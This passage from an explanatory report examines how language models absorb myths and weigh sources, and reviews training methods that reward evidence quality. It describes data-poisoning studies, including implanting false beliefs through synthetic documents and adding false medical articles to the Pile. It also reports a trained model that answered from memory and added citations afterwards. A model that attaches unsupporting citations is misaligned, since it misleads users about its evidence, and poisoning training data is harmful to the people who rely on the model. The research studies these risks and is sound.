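With random errors, the largest of these models favoured the correct answer by only nine points above chance. Comparing the correct answer with a single error would have made this preference look about three times as large. A second set of problems gave almost the same result at that model size, 59.4%.

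Small models spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%.

When all the errors followed one false rule, no model favoured the correct answer. The false rule was as common as the true one and just as easy to predict, so the models learned both.

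### Errors that follow a pattern

Krestnikov then trained larger models (up to 3.08 billion parameters) and added errors that looked varied but followed a pattern. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts to add to the correct product. The table shows the correct answer's share on new problems, counting all possible errors and using answers of equal length.

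| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Errors with a learnable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

The correct answer lost its advantage when the models could learn to predict the errors. A score below 50% may mean only that the models were less sure of the correct answer, not that they preferred the false ones. In a direct comparison with the error that fit the pattern, the correct answer still got about 65%.

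The paper's title refers to the idea that training favours whatever is easiest to compress. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If compression were the whole explanation, the correct answer's share should rise as the false rules get more complicated. Krestnikov tested this with false rules containing between one and 64 stored numbers, and the share didn't rise with complexity. In another test, going from one false rule to two raised the success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share stayed at 48%. The increase in pairwise success was the main evidence in the first version of the paper.

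Some consistent errors survived less well than others. In the complexity test, models of every size favored the correct answer over the simplest false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models are also tiny by current standards, and mathematics has definite answers that a model can work out. The results therefore show what prediction can and can't do under controlled conditions, but they don't measure how often a commercial chatbot learns a myth.

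Even a model with no preference for truth can learn a right answer from text that is mostly wrong, provided the errors differ. When an 86-million-parameter model was trained on text with four random errors for each correct solution, it gave the correct answer a probability of 36%. If a model gives its most likely answer, 36% can be enough for the correct one, because several errors split the other 64%.

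### Why a folk theory is harder to filter out

Popular myths are usually consistent errors. Articles about learning styles use the same few labels and give the same advice, so a model can easily predict them. If Krestnikov's results carry over to ordinary text, learning to predict text does little by itself to make a model favour the research over the myth, and the model may then favour whichever appears more often. Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training examples followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

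Some misinformation is less consistent, such as the conflicting advice from promoters of carnivore diets. By the same reasoning, a model would learn their shared enthusiasm for red meat more easily than any one promoter's list of permitted foods. Both applications are inferences, since Krestnikov didn't train models on folk theories. The closest test replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals.

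A much larger model also learned consistent falsehoods well. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one case, the claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when 350°F is typical. The fine-tuned model then used 450°F in recipes and in code for a smart oven. For most types of claim, the model also kept affirming the claim when another model pointed out contradictions over four turns.

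Making the documents more consistent and direct strengthened the effect a lot, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Models usually learned the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one).

The method worked less well on claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The probability the original model assigned to a claim explained about 60% of the variation in how well the model adopted it.

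This matters for folk theories because most of them are plausible. The idea that visual learners need pictures doesn't contradict anything else a model has learned about schools. A myth that contradicted many other facts might be easier to reject. Krestnikov found a hint of this after adding checks that tied the false rule's answers to other kinds of problem. The models then chose the correct answer in 60% to 71% of pairs, instead of about half, though Krestnikov didn't repeat this test with the better measure.

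### Falsehoods that appear together

A model may also learn to recognize false claims because they tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can predict such pages better if it tracks whether the text so far has been true.

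In one study, researchers trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The models memorised the correct statements within about 1,000 training steps, but their activations did not clearly separate true pairs from false ones until about step 7,500. At that point, the models became less sure of the correct second statement when the first was wrong.

Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly. When two false sentences came before a question about which language someone spoke, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely than after two true ones.

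In these experiments, though, "true" means the most common answer in the training text. A model that had learned a myth as the usual answer would treat the myth as true and might treat a page as unreliable for rejecting it.

Evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also limited. Ravfogel and colleagues used articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false, and found that pairs of false events occurred in the same article twice as often as expected by chance. But a "false" event in this labelling is one that didn't happen, so an accurate report of a cancelled meeting can contain one. The result therefore doesn't show that inaccurate claims tend to appear together.

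Clustering would probably help more with conspiracy theories than with myths that appear in respectable sources. Teaching guides often recommend matching lessons to learning styles beside good advice about feedback and revision, so the surrounding text would give a model no sign that the recommendation is poorly supported. This might help explain why chatbots did better on vaccines than on nutrition in Tiller's audit. Vaccine myths often appear with other conspiracy theories, while diet myths appear in ordinary recipes and magazines, though nobody has measured either pattern.

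More pretraining doesn't steadily improve a model's ability to tell what is true from what sounds true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from many points in its pretraining. Each prompt gave correctly labeled examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then had to label surprising truths and common misconceptions. Its accuracy rose and fell suddenly throughout training, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable.

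The obvious examples fit two rules equally well, "label what is true" and "label what sounds true", and the model seems to have switched between them. The sudden drops therefore don't mean that the model lost information about the facts. A model may contain the information that a misconception is false and still label it by how plausible it sounds.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model could also learn which sources are reliable from how often other text confirms them. If an encyclopedia's statements regularly help to predict other pages and a gossip forum's don't, learning more from the encyclopedia would improve the model's predictions.

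In an experiment first reported in 2023, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked for this effect in Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people random aliases and trained the model in two stages:

1. The model saw questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living, and separate statements saying who each alias was. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.
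2. The model saw statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage showed which statements were right.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. Its answers were more in line with the statements that carried the reliable tag, so what it learned about the tags in the first stage had changed how much it learned from new statements in the second. The effect was small but clear over 20 repeats. It became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

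The researchers found no sign that the model looked up a statement's source when answering. They couldn't use probes of its activations to identify which tag had introduced an alias. The tag seems to have affected how the model stored the statement, so a model that learned this way might be unable to identify the source of an answer.

When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that it trusts the reliable tag more. The researchers couldn't explain this result, and it didn't occur when they trained the model on everything at once.

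In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect in a simpler test with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

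When TechNews had been right about all 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's description for 98% of the new ones. It did so for 100% when TechNews had been right 90% of the time, and for 92% when TechNews had been right 75% of the time. When each outlet had been right half the time, the model chose TechNews in 60% of cases, which is close to an even split. But the model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

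*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both results as the model inferring the explanation that best fits its training text, which is that one source is reliable. But in both experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training text. A wellness site whose claims match thousands of testimonials would count as reliable by that standard. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model by seeming to confirm one another.

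A source's track record can also outweigh direct evidence. In a variation of the alias experiment, the first tag was right 95% of the time instead of always. The model relied more on that tag's wrong statements than on the other tag's right ones, even though the answers in its training text showed which statements were right. A model that learned to rely on a good medical journal in this way might also absorb the journal's findings that later failed to replicate.

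### Does this happen in larger models?

Both experiments are old and used artificial text with clear labels. Web pages don't carry such labels, although developers could add them. Later work only weakly supports the idea that large models learn more from credible sources.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by changing the people and institutions in their generated documents. Some versions named real, well-known institutions, others invented ones, and others none. Llama 3.3 70B learned the false claims equally well from every version. If pretraining had taught it to learn more from well-known institutions, it should have learned the claims better from the documents that named them. Replacing technical language with everyday words made the model learn the claims somewhat less well, but it also made the documents more generic.

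The test could easily have missed a modest effect of credibility. All 40,000 documents made the same claim, which left little for other clues to add. Credibility should matter most when documents are few and disagree, as with a new finding about a supplement. A better test would train a model on equal numbers of conflicting documents from two real sources with very different records of accuracy.

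Other studies name sources in the prompt, so they show what a model has learned about sources but not how it learned it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models respond more to how popular a source is than to how reliable it is. Popular sources presumably appear more often in the training text, so this preference may be another effect of frequency. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a topic from two documents and ignore the untrustworthy one. With Reuters as the reliable source, the untrustworthy document influenced 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's.

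*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates misjudging a source from failing to use a correct judgement. Several Qwen models judged sources' track records correctly but didn't use those judgements. Better pretraining text might improve a model's judgement of sources without making the model use it.

### A small share of false medical text

False text can affect a model's answers even when it is rare. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre that led a *Nature Medicine* study published in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training collection, by replacing some of its text with false medical articles written by AI. Models trained on the altered text were significantly more likely to give harmful answers, even when the false articles made up only 0.001% of the collection.

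That is one part in 100,000, but the share of text on the same subject probably matters more. In a collection of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens, or about 20,000 documents of 500 tokens each. For a narrow medical topic, that could be as much as all the accurate text. It is also more than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that were usually enough in the experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, although that model was trained on them in a concentrated burst after pretraining.

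The effect was modest at that level. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% when prompts were designed to elicit them. The models' scores on standard tests didn't change, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* quotes the news site Ars Technica, which points out that the study found no level below which false text is harmless.

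The researchers altered a copy of a training collection, so the study doesn't show that anyone has corrupted a commercial chatbot. It is also weak evidence of how models handle ordinary myths, which people have repeated for decades and often rebutted. But it makes it less convincing to argue, as people commonly do, that good text will outweigh bad text because there is much more of it overall, since there may be hardly any good text on an obscure supplement.

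The team also built a program that compares a model's medical statements with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were false alarms. It can check a model's answers regardless of what the model learned in training, but it can't settle questions the database doesn't cover.

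### What post-training adds

Post-training often changes how a model uses learned information more than it changes the information itself. Chen and colleagues needed only 300 examples to teach GPT-4o-mini to refuse illogical drug requests, probably because the model had already learned which names referred to the same drug.

Teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning is difficult. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on accurate text from outside sources wrote long answers that were less factual than those from models fine-tuned on text they had generated themselves. This may be because training a model to state facts it doesn't know also teaches it to make statements without knowing whether they're true.

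The cake experiment shows that later training can change what a model treats as true, since Llama 3.3 70B had already been through post-training. Generated conversations worked as well as documents in that experiment, provided the model learned to predict both sides. But the training took thousands of consistent examples for a single claim, and it worked for false claims. Developers could presumably correct a myth the same way if they knew which claims needed correcting.

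The results of post-training also depend on the model it starts from. Wen and colleagues gave the same post-training to two versions of OLMo 3, one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and the other after 4.9 trillion. After post-training on mathematics, the earlier version scored 36.3% on a test of graduate-level science and the later one 29.8%. They didn't repeat their test of common misconceptions after post-training, so the effect on misconceptions is unknown.

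The study of factuality training found that the best way to choose which of a model's own statements to use for fine-tuning was to predict which were true with a probe on the model's activations. This worked better than keeping only the statements that outside documents supported. The result is useful for ordinary errors, but a probe of this kind relies on what the model learned in pretraining. If the model had absorbed a myth as the usual answer, the probe would probably classify the myth as true.

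## Can models be trained to give better evidence more weight?

Models learn only a little about how reliable sources are on their own, and prompts that tell them how to weigh sources help some models much more than others. Researchers have therefore tried to teach models to weigh evidence better during pretraining and post-training, or to sort the evidence before a model reads it. These methods raise test scores, and some make a model much more likely to cite documents that support what it says. But the tests seldom include a strong study and a weak one that disagree, so they provide little evidence about which one a model would follow.

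### Filtering and labelling the training text

The simplest approach is to leave poor text out of pretraining. To build FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of web pages, developers had a language model rate several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a classifier to imitate these ratings and kept only the pages it scored at about 3 or more. "Quality" here means usefulness for teaching. A clear guide to learning styles could score highly, because the classifier doesn't check a page's claims against studies.

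Developers can also keep the pages and tell the model where each one came from, a method called metadata conditioning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each site's web address above its documents for the first 90% of pretraining. The model could use the address to predict the document, but didn't have to predict the address itself. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would learn to work without them. Without this last step, a model got only 28.8% of a set of hard science questions right when tested without addresses, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model.

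A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with the full method on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and 56.7% with 240 billion tokens. The method therefore either gained one percentage point or saved a third of the data. Stricter filtering gained 0.3 points.

One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The addresses raised the model's score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but stricter filtering and extra data each raised it to 37.8%. The test has about 800 questions, so each score has a margin of error of roughly three points. The addresses may have helped the model reject misconceptions, but not clearly more than the extra data did.

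Gao and colleagues could also steer the trained model by putting a web address above a question. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model got 60.9% right with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also worked if the name suited the task. The model must have been using what those names suggest, since invented sites have no record of being right or wrong.

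### Which labels help?

The idea of marking good text goes back at least to Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which used artificial facts to measure how much knowledge a model can store. In one example, mixing junk into the training text cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of all the useful text reduced that to a factor of two. The model learned to favor the marked text without being told that it was useful. But the junk only competed with the useful facts for space and didn't contradict them, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when marked and unmarked text disagree.

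Two studies from the Swiss university EPFL tested which labels help models train on real web pages. In the first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained without labels on all 100 billion. Labels for topic or educational quality didn't speed up training, and adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit. The addresses helped only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the model averaged 46.9%, against 46.7% for ordinary training.

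Fan and colleagues also tried Gao's method of dropping the addresses near the end of training, and found no gain over ordinary training. They used a different collection, model and test software, any of which might explain why their result differed from Gao's.

The second study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores do help if they are precise enough. The earlier labels had rounded each score to 3, 4 or 5, while the new ones kept one decimal place. A model trained with the more precise scores matched the ordinary model's 100-billion-token performance after 60 billion tokens. At the end of training, it averaged 47.3% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. Detailed topic labels gave the same final average, but the model needed 80 billion tokens to match the ordinary one. A model given both the web address and the precise quality score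 learned faster at first but ended up no better than one with no labels.

Detailed labels seem to help a model by letting it group similar documents. If the quality labels worked by marking which pages are reliable, three grades should have helped at least a little, and topic labels shouldn't have helped at all. Gao and colleagues reached much the same conclusion after replacing the addresses with meaningless codes, which still let the model group pages by site.

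All of these studies measured how fast a model learned and how well it did on general tests. None tested whether the model favored better sources when sources disagreed. Labels might even make it easier to learn both sides, because a model can store "wellness sites recommend this supplement" alongside "medical journals found no benefit" and produce whichever matches the source address in the prompt. That would help a developer who always asks for the journal's version, but it wouldn't determine what the model tells a user who gives no address.

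### How a reward for right answers can go wrong

Extra training on medical text didn't help models judge studies in the MedEvidence benchmark. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model tries a task many times and learns from a score, called a reward. The methods below all use a version in which the model answers the same question several times and the program compares the attempts:

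advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct attempts then get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones.

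Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model the same reward whether it read the evidence carefully or guessed. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical documents before answering, first on examples of good searches and answers, then by reinforcement learning with a reward based almost entirely on the answer. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards.

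### Rewarding a model for sticking to its sources

To fix this, Chen and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the model's summary followed from a document it cited. A separate program estimated the probability that the document supported each claim, and claims below a threshold counted as unsupported. Smaller terms in the reward encouraged relevant searches and discouraged unnecessary ones. The share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, the largest improvement in any of these studies, and accuracy stayed at 75.1%.

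It doesn't make the model prefer better studies, though. A claim that collagen relieves joint pain would earn full marks if the model accurately cited a small trial run by a collagen company. The reward for searching depends on how closely a document matches the query, and the models in Wan and colleagues' early test relied too much on that same match. If a search returned only pages that repeated a myth, a model that had learned the right answer would get no credit for it unless it could find a supporting document. Preventing a model from relying on memory is therefore harmful when its memory is better than the search results, although it helps when its memory is worse.

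In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) also rewarded models for agreeing with the supplied text. They trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer American bar exam questions. For the smallest Llama model they used, the share of predicted diagnoses that were both correct and clearly supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Its score for matching the recorded diagnoses also rose, from 37.0 to 54.5 out of 100.

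Their reward gives up to one point for format, one for a correct answer and two for agreement with the evidence. To measure agreement, a program compares the model's reasoning with each document in turn and calculates

support = probability that the document implies the reasoning − probability that it contradicts it.

Each result runs from −1 to 1. The program keeps only the result furthest from zero and rescales it to between 0 and 2. If one article supports the reasoning at 0.9 and four contradict it at −0.8, the program keeps the 0.9 and the model earns 1.9 out of 2 points. Averaging all five articles would give −0.46, which would earn about 0.5 points.

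Keeping the strongest result makes sense for a hospital record, because most sections contain nothing about any one diagnosis. It would be a poor way to judge a body of studies, because a model could score nearly full marks by following one favourable study and ignoring four that found the opposite, however good those four were.

### Rewarding each step of an appraisal

Doctors who practise evidence-based medicine learn to ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the result. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned these five steps into a training reward. Clinicians helped write 26 yes-or-no criteria. The researchers tested them on 300 examples of medical reasoning, merged overlapping criteria and dropped any that nearly all the examples passed or nearly all failed, which left 15.

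During training, a language model marks each step of an attempt against the criteria that apply to it. A search has to meet the criteria for acquiring evidence, for example, but not those for the final answer. The program compares each step with steps that other attempts took after seeing similar evidence, and combines the two kinds of feedback:

advantage of a step = advantage of the final answer + 0.05 × advantage of the step's own marks.

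The second term is small. If a correct attempt has an advantage of 1, a step in it whose marks are two standard deviations above average gets 1.1 instead of 1. But when all attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, the first term is zero and only the marks separate good attempts from bad.

The researchers tested two small Qwen3 models on seven sets of medical questions.

| Average accuracy | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
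|---|---|---|
| Search, no extra training | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Marks for the attempt as a whole added | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Marks for each step added (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

FaithMed scored about nine points higher than search alone and 5.8 points higher than training that rewarded only right answers. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 10.8, which doesn't match its results. Giving the same marks to a whole attempt hardly helped, probably because a good search then lost credit when a poor appraisal followed it.

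More than half of the larger model's gain over training with the reward for right answers came from one test, MedCalc-Bench, where its score rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. That test requires finding the right medical formula and applying it carefully, for example to calculate a patient's body mass index. This skill has little to do with judging studies.

The criteria for appraisal don't cover study design either. One requires the model to report cited passages accurately, another to point out when passages conflict, and the third to admit when the passages don't answer the question. The 4-billion-parameter model met 48.5% of these criteria after training, up from 26.1%. But it could meet the criterion on conflicting passages by writing that two studies disagree, without considering that one is a large trial and the other a survey of 40 people. Rewarding such answers could encourage false balance.

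A criterion for the next step partly makes up for this by rewarding a model for explaining why it relied on the most direct or authoritative evidence, such as an official vaccination guideline instead of a general background article. GRADE raters consider directness too, but authority is a weaker guide because an official guideline can rest on poor studies. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while making unsupported claims.

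### Rewarding better types of study

Only one of these training methods rewards evidence explicitly for its place in an evidence hierarchy. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R3*, trained models in three stages, first to reason about medical questions, then to search well, and finally to do both together. In the second stage, a language model sorts every document the trained model finds into one of six levels, and each level earns a fixed number of points:

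- Systematic review: 6
- Randomised controlled trial: 5
- Cohort study, which follows groups of people over time: 4
- Case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with people who don't: 3
- Case report or series: 2
- Expert opinion or background information: 1

The quality score is the average of the documents' points. The program then rescales it and adds a second score for how much of the model's reasoning came from documents, along with rewards for format and a correct answer. The table applies the points to two sets of documents a model might find when asked whether a supplement prevents colds.

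| Documents found | Points | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| A good systematic review, a large randomised trial and an expert's commentary | 6, 5, 1 | 4 |
| Three small, badly run randomised trials | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

The second set scores higher, although a careful reader would prefer the first. The commentary lowers the first set's average, even if it explains the review correctly. Without the commentary, the first set would score 5.5. Averaging can therefore discourage a model from looking at useful background. The points also don't reflect how well the trials were run.

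The language model that assigns the levels agreed fairly well with two clinical researchers on 150 documents (weighted kappa 0.74). Some documents fit the scale badly, though. The collection includes 10,000 clinical guidelines, and the scale has no level for a guideline based on a systematic review.

Med-R3 raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average on nine medical tests to 56.0%, compared with 50.0% for the better of two general methods for training models to search. When Lu and colleagues removed only the quality score, which gives points for study type, the average fell by 1.8 percentage points to 54.2%. The score may have worked by steering the model towards research papers and away from encyclopedia entries, which would help in an exam even if the model didn't distinguish between a trial and a cohort study.

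A model may also find a good study without relying on it. Two physicians examined 300 questions that a larger model trained with Med-R3 had got wrong. In 14% of them, the model had overlooked high-quality evidence. When asked which diabetes drug was most likely to cause low blood sugar, it overlooked a large 2023 trial that pointed to glimepiride and cited a 2020 observational study that pointed to rosiglitazone. In another 33%, it had found the right documents but misread them, for instance by treating a correlation as a cause.

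The reward may partly explain the first kind of mistake. It gives points for finding strong studies and for using documents, but using a weak document earns as much as using a strong one. The last stage of training drops both scores and rewards only format and correct answers. In the MedAgent-R1 experiment, a reward dominated by correct answers made a model's citations worse, so the last stage could undo some of what the model learned in the second stage.

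### Sorting studies before the model reads them

Developers can also leave the model alone and change what it reads. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, borrowed ideas from meta-analysis, the statistical method reviewers use to combine studies. Their system finds 15 articles for each question and sorts them before passing between one and four to the model that answers. It works in three steps:

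1. Reliability: each article gets 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then checks for problems such as poor randomisation, missing data and bias.
2. Consistency: a language model decides whether each article supports or opposes each possible answer. The system removes articles that add a lot of disagreement, unless their reliability score is high.
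3. Applicability: a language model compares the people, treatments and outcomes in each article with the patient in the question.

The final score is the squared reliability score times the applicability score, so doubling an article's reliability quadruples its final score. This method is closer to GRADE than Med-R3's fixed points are, because a badly run trial can lose its advantage over a good cohort study.

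The second step has a serious flaw. A real meta-analysis gives large studies more weight because their estimates are more precise. Sun and colleagues gave every study the same weight because most of the articles didn't report the numbers needed to calculate precision. A trial with 10,000 patients therefore counts no more than one with 40 when the system identifies articles that disagree with the rest. If many small studies agree and a large one contradicts them, the system keeps the large one only if its reliability score is above the cut-off.

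The table gives each model's best accuracy on exam questions from MedQA, a standard medical test. The Llama result comes from at most 300 questions and the Qwen results from 5,000.

| Model | No articles | Articles in random order | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 32.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.6% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58.4% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
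| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.1% | 60.3% | 64.3% |

META-RAG's headline gain of 11.4 points is for Llama 3 8B, compared with giving the model randomly ordered articles. But those articles made every model in the table less accurate than having none. Much of the gain therefore comes from undoing harm caused by the search. Compared with no articles, META-RAG raised Llama's accuracy by 5.3 points and the largest Qwen model's by about two, but it made the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters less accurate. The researchers expect little or no gain for models that already know most of the answers, which would include today's leading ones.

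The researchers also retested Llama with each step removed in turn. Its best score fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability check, to 38.7% without the consistency check, and to 34.7% without the applicability check. The sample is small, but choosing studies of similar patients seems to have helped at least as much as choosing reliable ones.

### Why a fixed ranking is a poor target

A reward based on study type teaches a model the part of an evidence hierarchy that is easiest to apply but also easiest to get wrong. GRADE also starts from study type, but raters can then adjust the grade, as with the observational studies of sleeping position and sudden infant death. Med-R3 would give a case-control study of that question 3 points and a tiny, poorly run trial 5. A prompt that ranked studies mainly by type also made DeepSeek V3 less accurate on MedEvidence, so the problem isn't limited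 to training.

The points would be even less useful in nutrition, which relies heavily on observational studies. A cohort study of coffee and cancer would earn 4 points whether or not it accounted for smoking, although only one that did would deserve much attention.

In psychology, the usual study is a randomised experiment, so the original studies of ego depletion and the much larger ones that failed to confirm them would all earn 5 points. Replications deliberately copy the original design, so a ranking by study type can't separate a finding from its failed replication. A useful reward for psychology would have to account for sample size, whether the researchers committed to an analysis in advance, and whether other teams got the same result.

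A ranking can also become easier to exploit once systems depend on it. In Med-R3, the language model assigns each document an evidence level based on its structure and characteristics. If chatbots favoured whatever looked like a systematic review, a supplement company could format its marketing to look like one.

FaithMed, Med-R3, MedAgent-R1 and META-RAG were tested on medical questions, mostly from exams, and EvidenceRL was tested on medical and legal questions. None of the five projects set out to test popular claims about food or psychology. Exam questions normally have one accepted answer, so a model can improve by finding the right textbook passage, without choosing between studies that disagree. The models were also small by current standards. All but EvidenceRL's largest had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026.

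A more direct approach would be to train a model on pairs of conflicting studies and reward it when its answer follows the stronger one. Researchers could include each pair twice, swapping the designs as in the learning styles example, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising which conclusion is right. Schuster and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated.

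The hard part would be deciding which study is stronger. For health and nutrition, developers could use the GRADE ratings in published systematic reviews, although reviewers sometimes disagree about them. For psychology, developers could use replication results, which are more objective. But researchers have produced only hundreds of replications, while Med-R3 used more than 10,000 training questions.

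## What should a model say when official advice, expert opinion and the studies conflict?

Anyone who trains or tests a model on evidence quality needs an answer key listing how well supported each claim is. Developers could take one from expert panels, government agencies or replication projects, but all three have been at the centre of serious disputes.

### Two readings of the evidence on red meat

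In October 2019, an international panel called NutriRECS advised adults to keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019) drew on four systematic reviews of health effects and one of people's values and preferences. Using GRADE, the panel rated its recommendations for both kinds of meat as weak and the evidence as low certainty. It did not consider the environment or animal welfare.

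Potts reports in *New Guidelines Challenge Current Red Meat Recommendations* that the vote was 11 to 3, and that the three dissenters wanted a weak recommendation to eat less red meat. The majority thought that, for most people, a possible drop in the risk of cancer and heart disease probably didn't justify giving up food they enjoyed and changing how they cooked.

Other experts were furious. Walter Willett, a former chair of nutrition at Harvard, called it "the most egregious abuse of data I've ever seen", as quoted in *Failing Grade for Annals of Internal Medicine Meat Studies*, a critique by Greger, a physician who promotes plant-based diets. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified processed meat as a cause of cancer and unprocessed red meat as a probable one.

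The two panels were partly answering different questions. The cancer agency assesses whether something can cause cancer, not how many people will get it. It estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. If 40 in 1,000 people would otherwise get the disease in their lifetime, about 47 in 1,000 would get it eating that much. Someone who loves bacon might accept that risk, but a health minister responsible for ten million people who eat that much would see 70,000 extra cases over their lifetimes.

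They also disagreed about how to grade the studies. Greger's first objection is that the NutriRECS reviews relied on GRADE. Critics argue that its low starting grade for observational studies predetermines the verdict, because nobody can run a thirty-year trial of eating meat. They would give more weight to large cohort studies that agree with one another, and to short trials showing that diet affects cholesterol and other risk factors.

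The difficulty of running better studies doesn't make the existing ones more reliable. GRADE's defenders can point to smoking, which nobody tested in long randomised trials either. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold, enough to raise the rating by two levels, from low to high. An 18% increase is much easier to explain by confounding, because people who eat a lot of processed meat also tend to smoke more and exercise less, and researchers can't adjust for these differences perfectly.

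That argument supports the low grade, but not everything the panel concluded from it. *Reviews find little evidence of adverse effects from meat consumption* (2019) reports that the guideline called meat "unlikely" to cause poor health, while allowing for a very small effect, but low certainty about a small harm isn't evidence that the harm is unlikely.

Marking "you needn't cut down on red meat" as right or wrong would therefore test which panel the model follows. A fairer test would give separate marks for how well the model describes the size of the possible effect, how well it describes the certainty of the evidence, and whether it explains that the decision depends partly on what the user values.

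### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

An official body can also change its position when the evidence hasn't changed. Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The old version of its *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) added that researchers had found no link with any vaccine ingredient.

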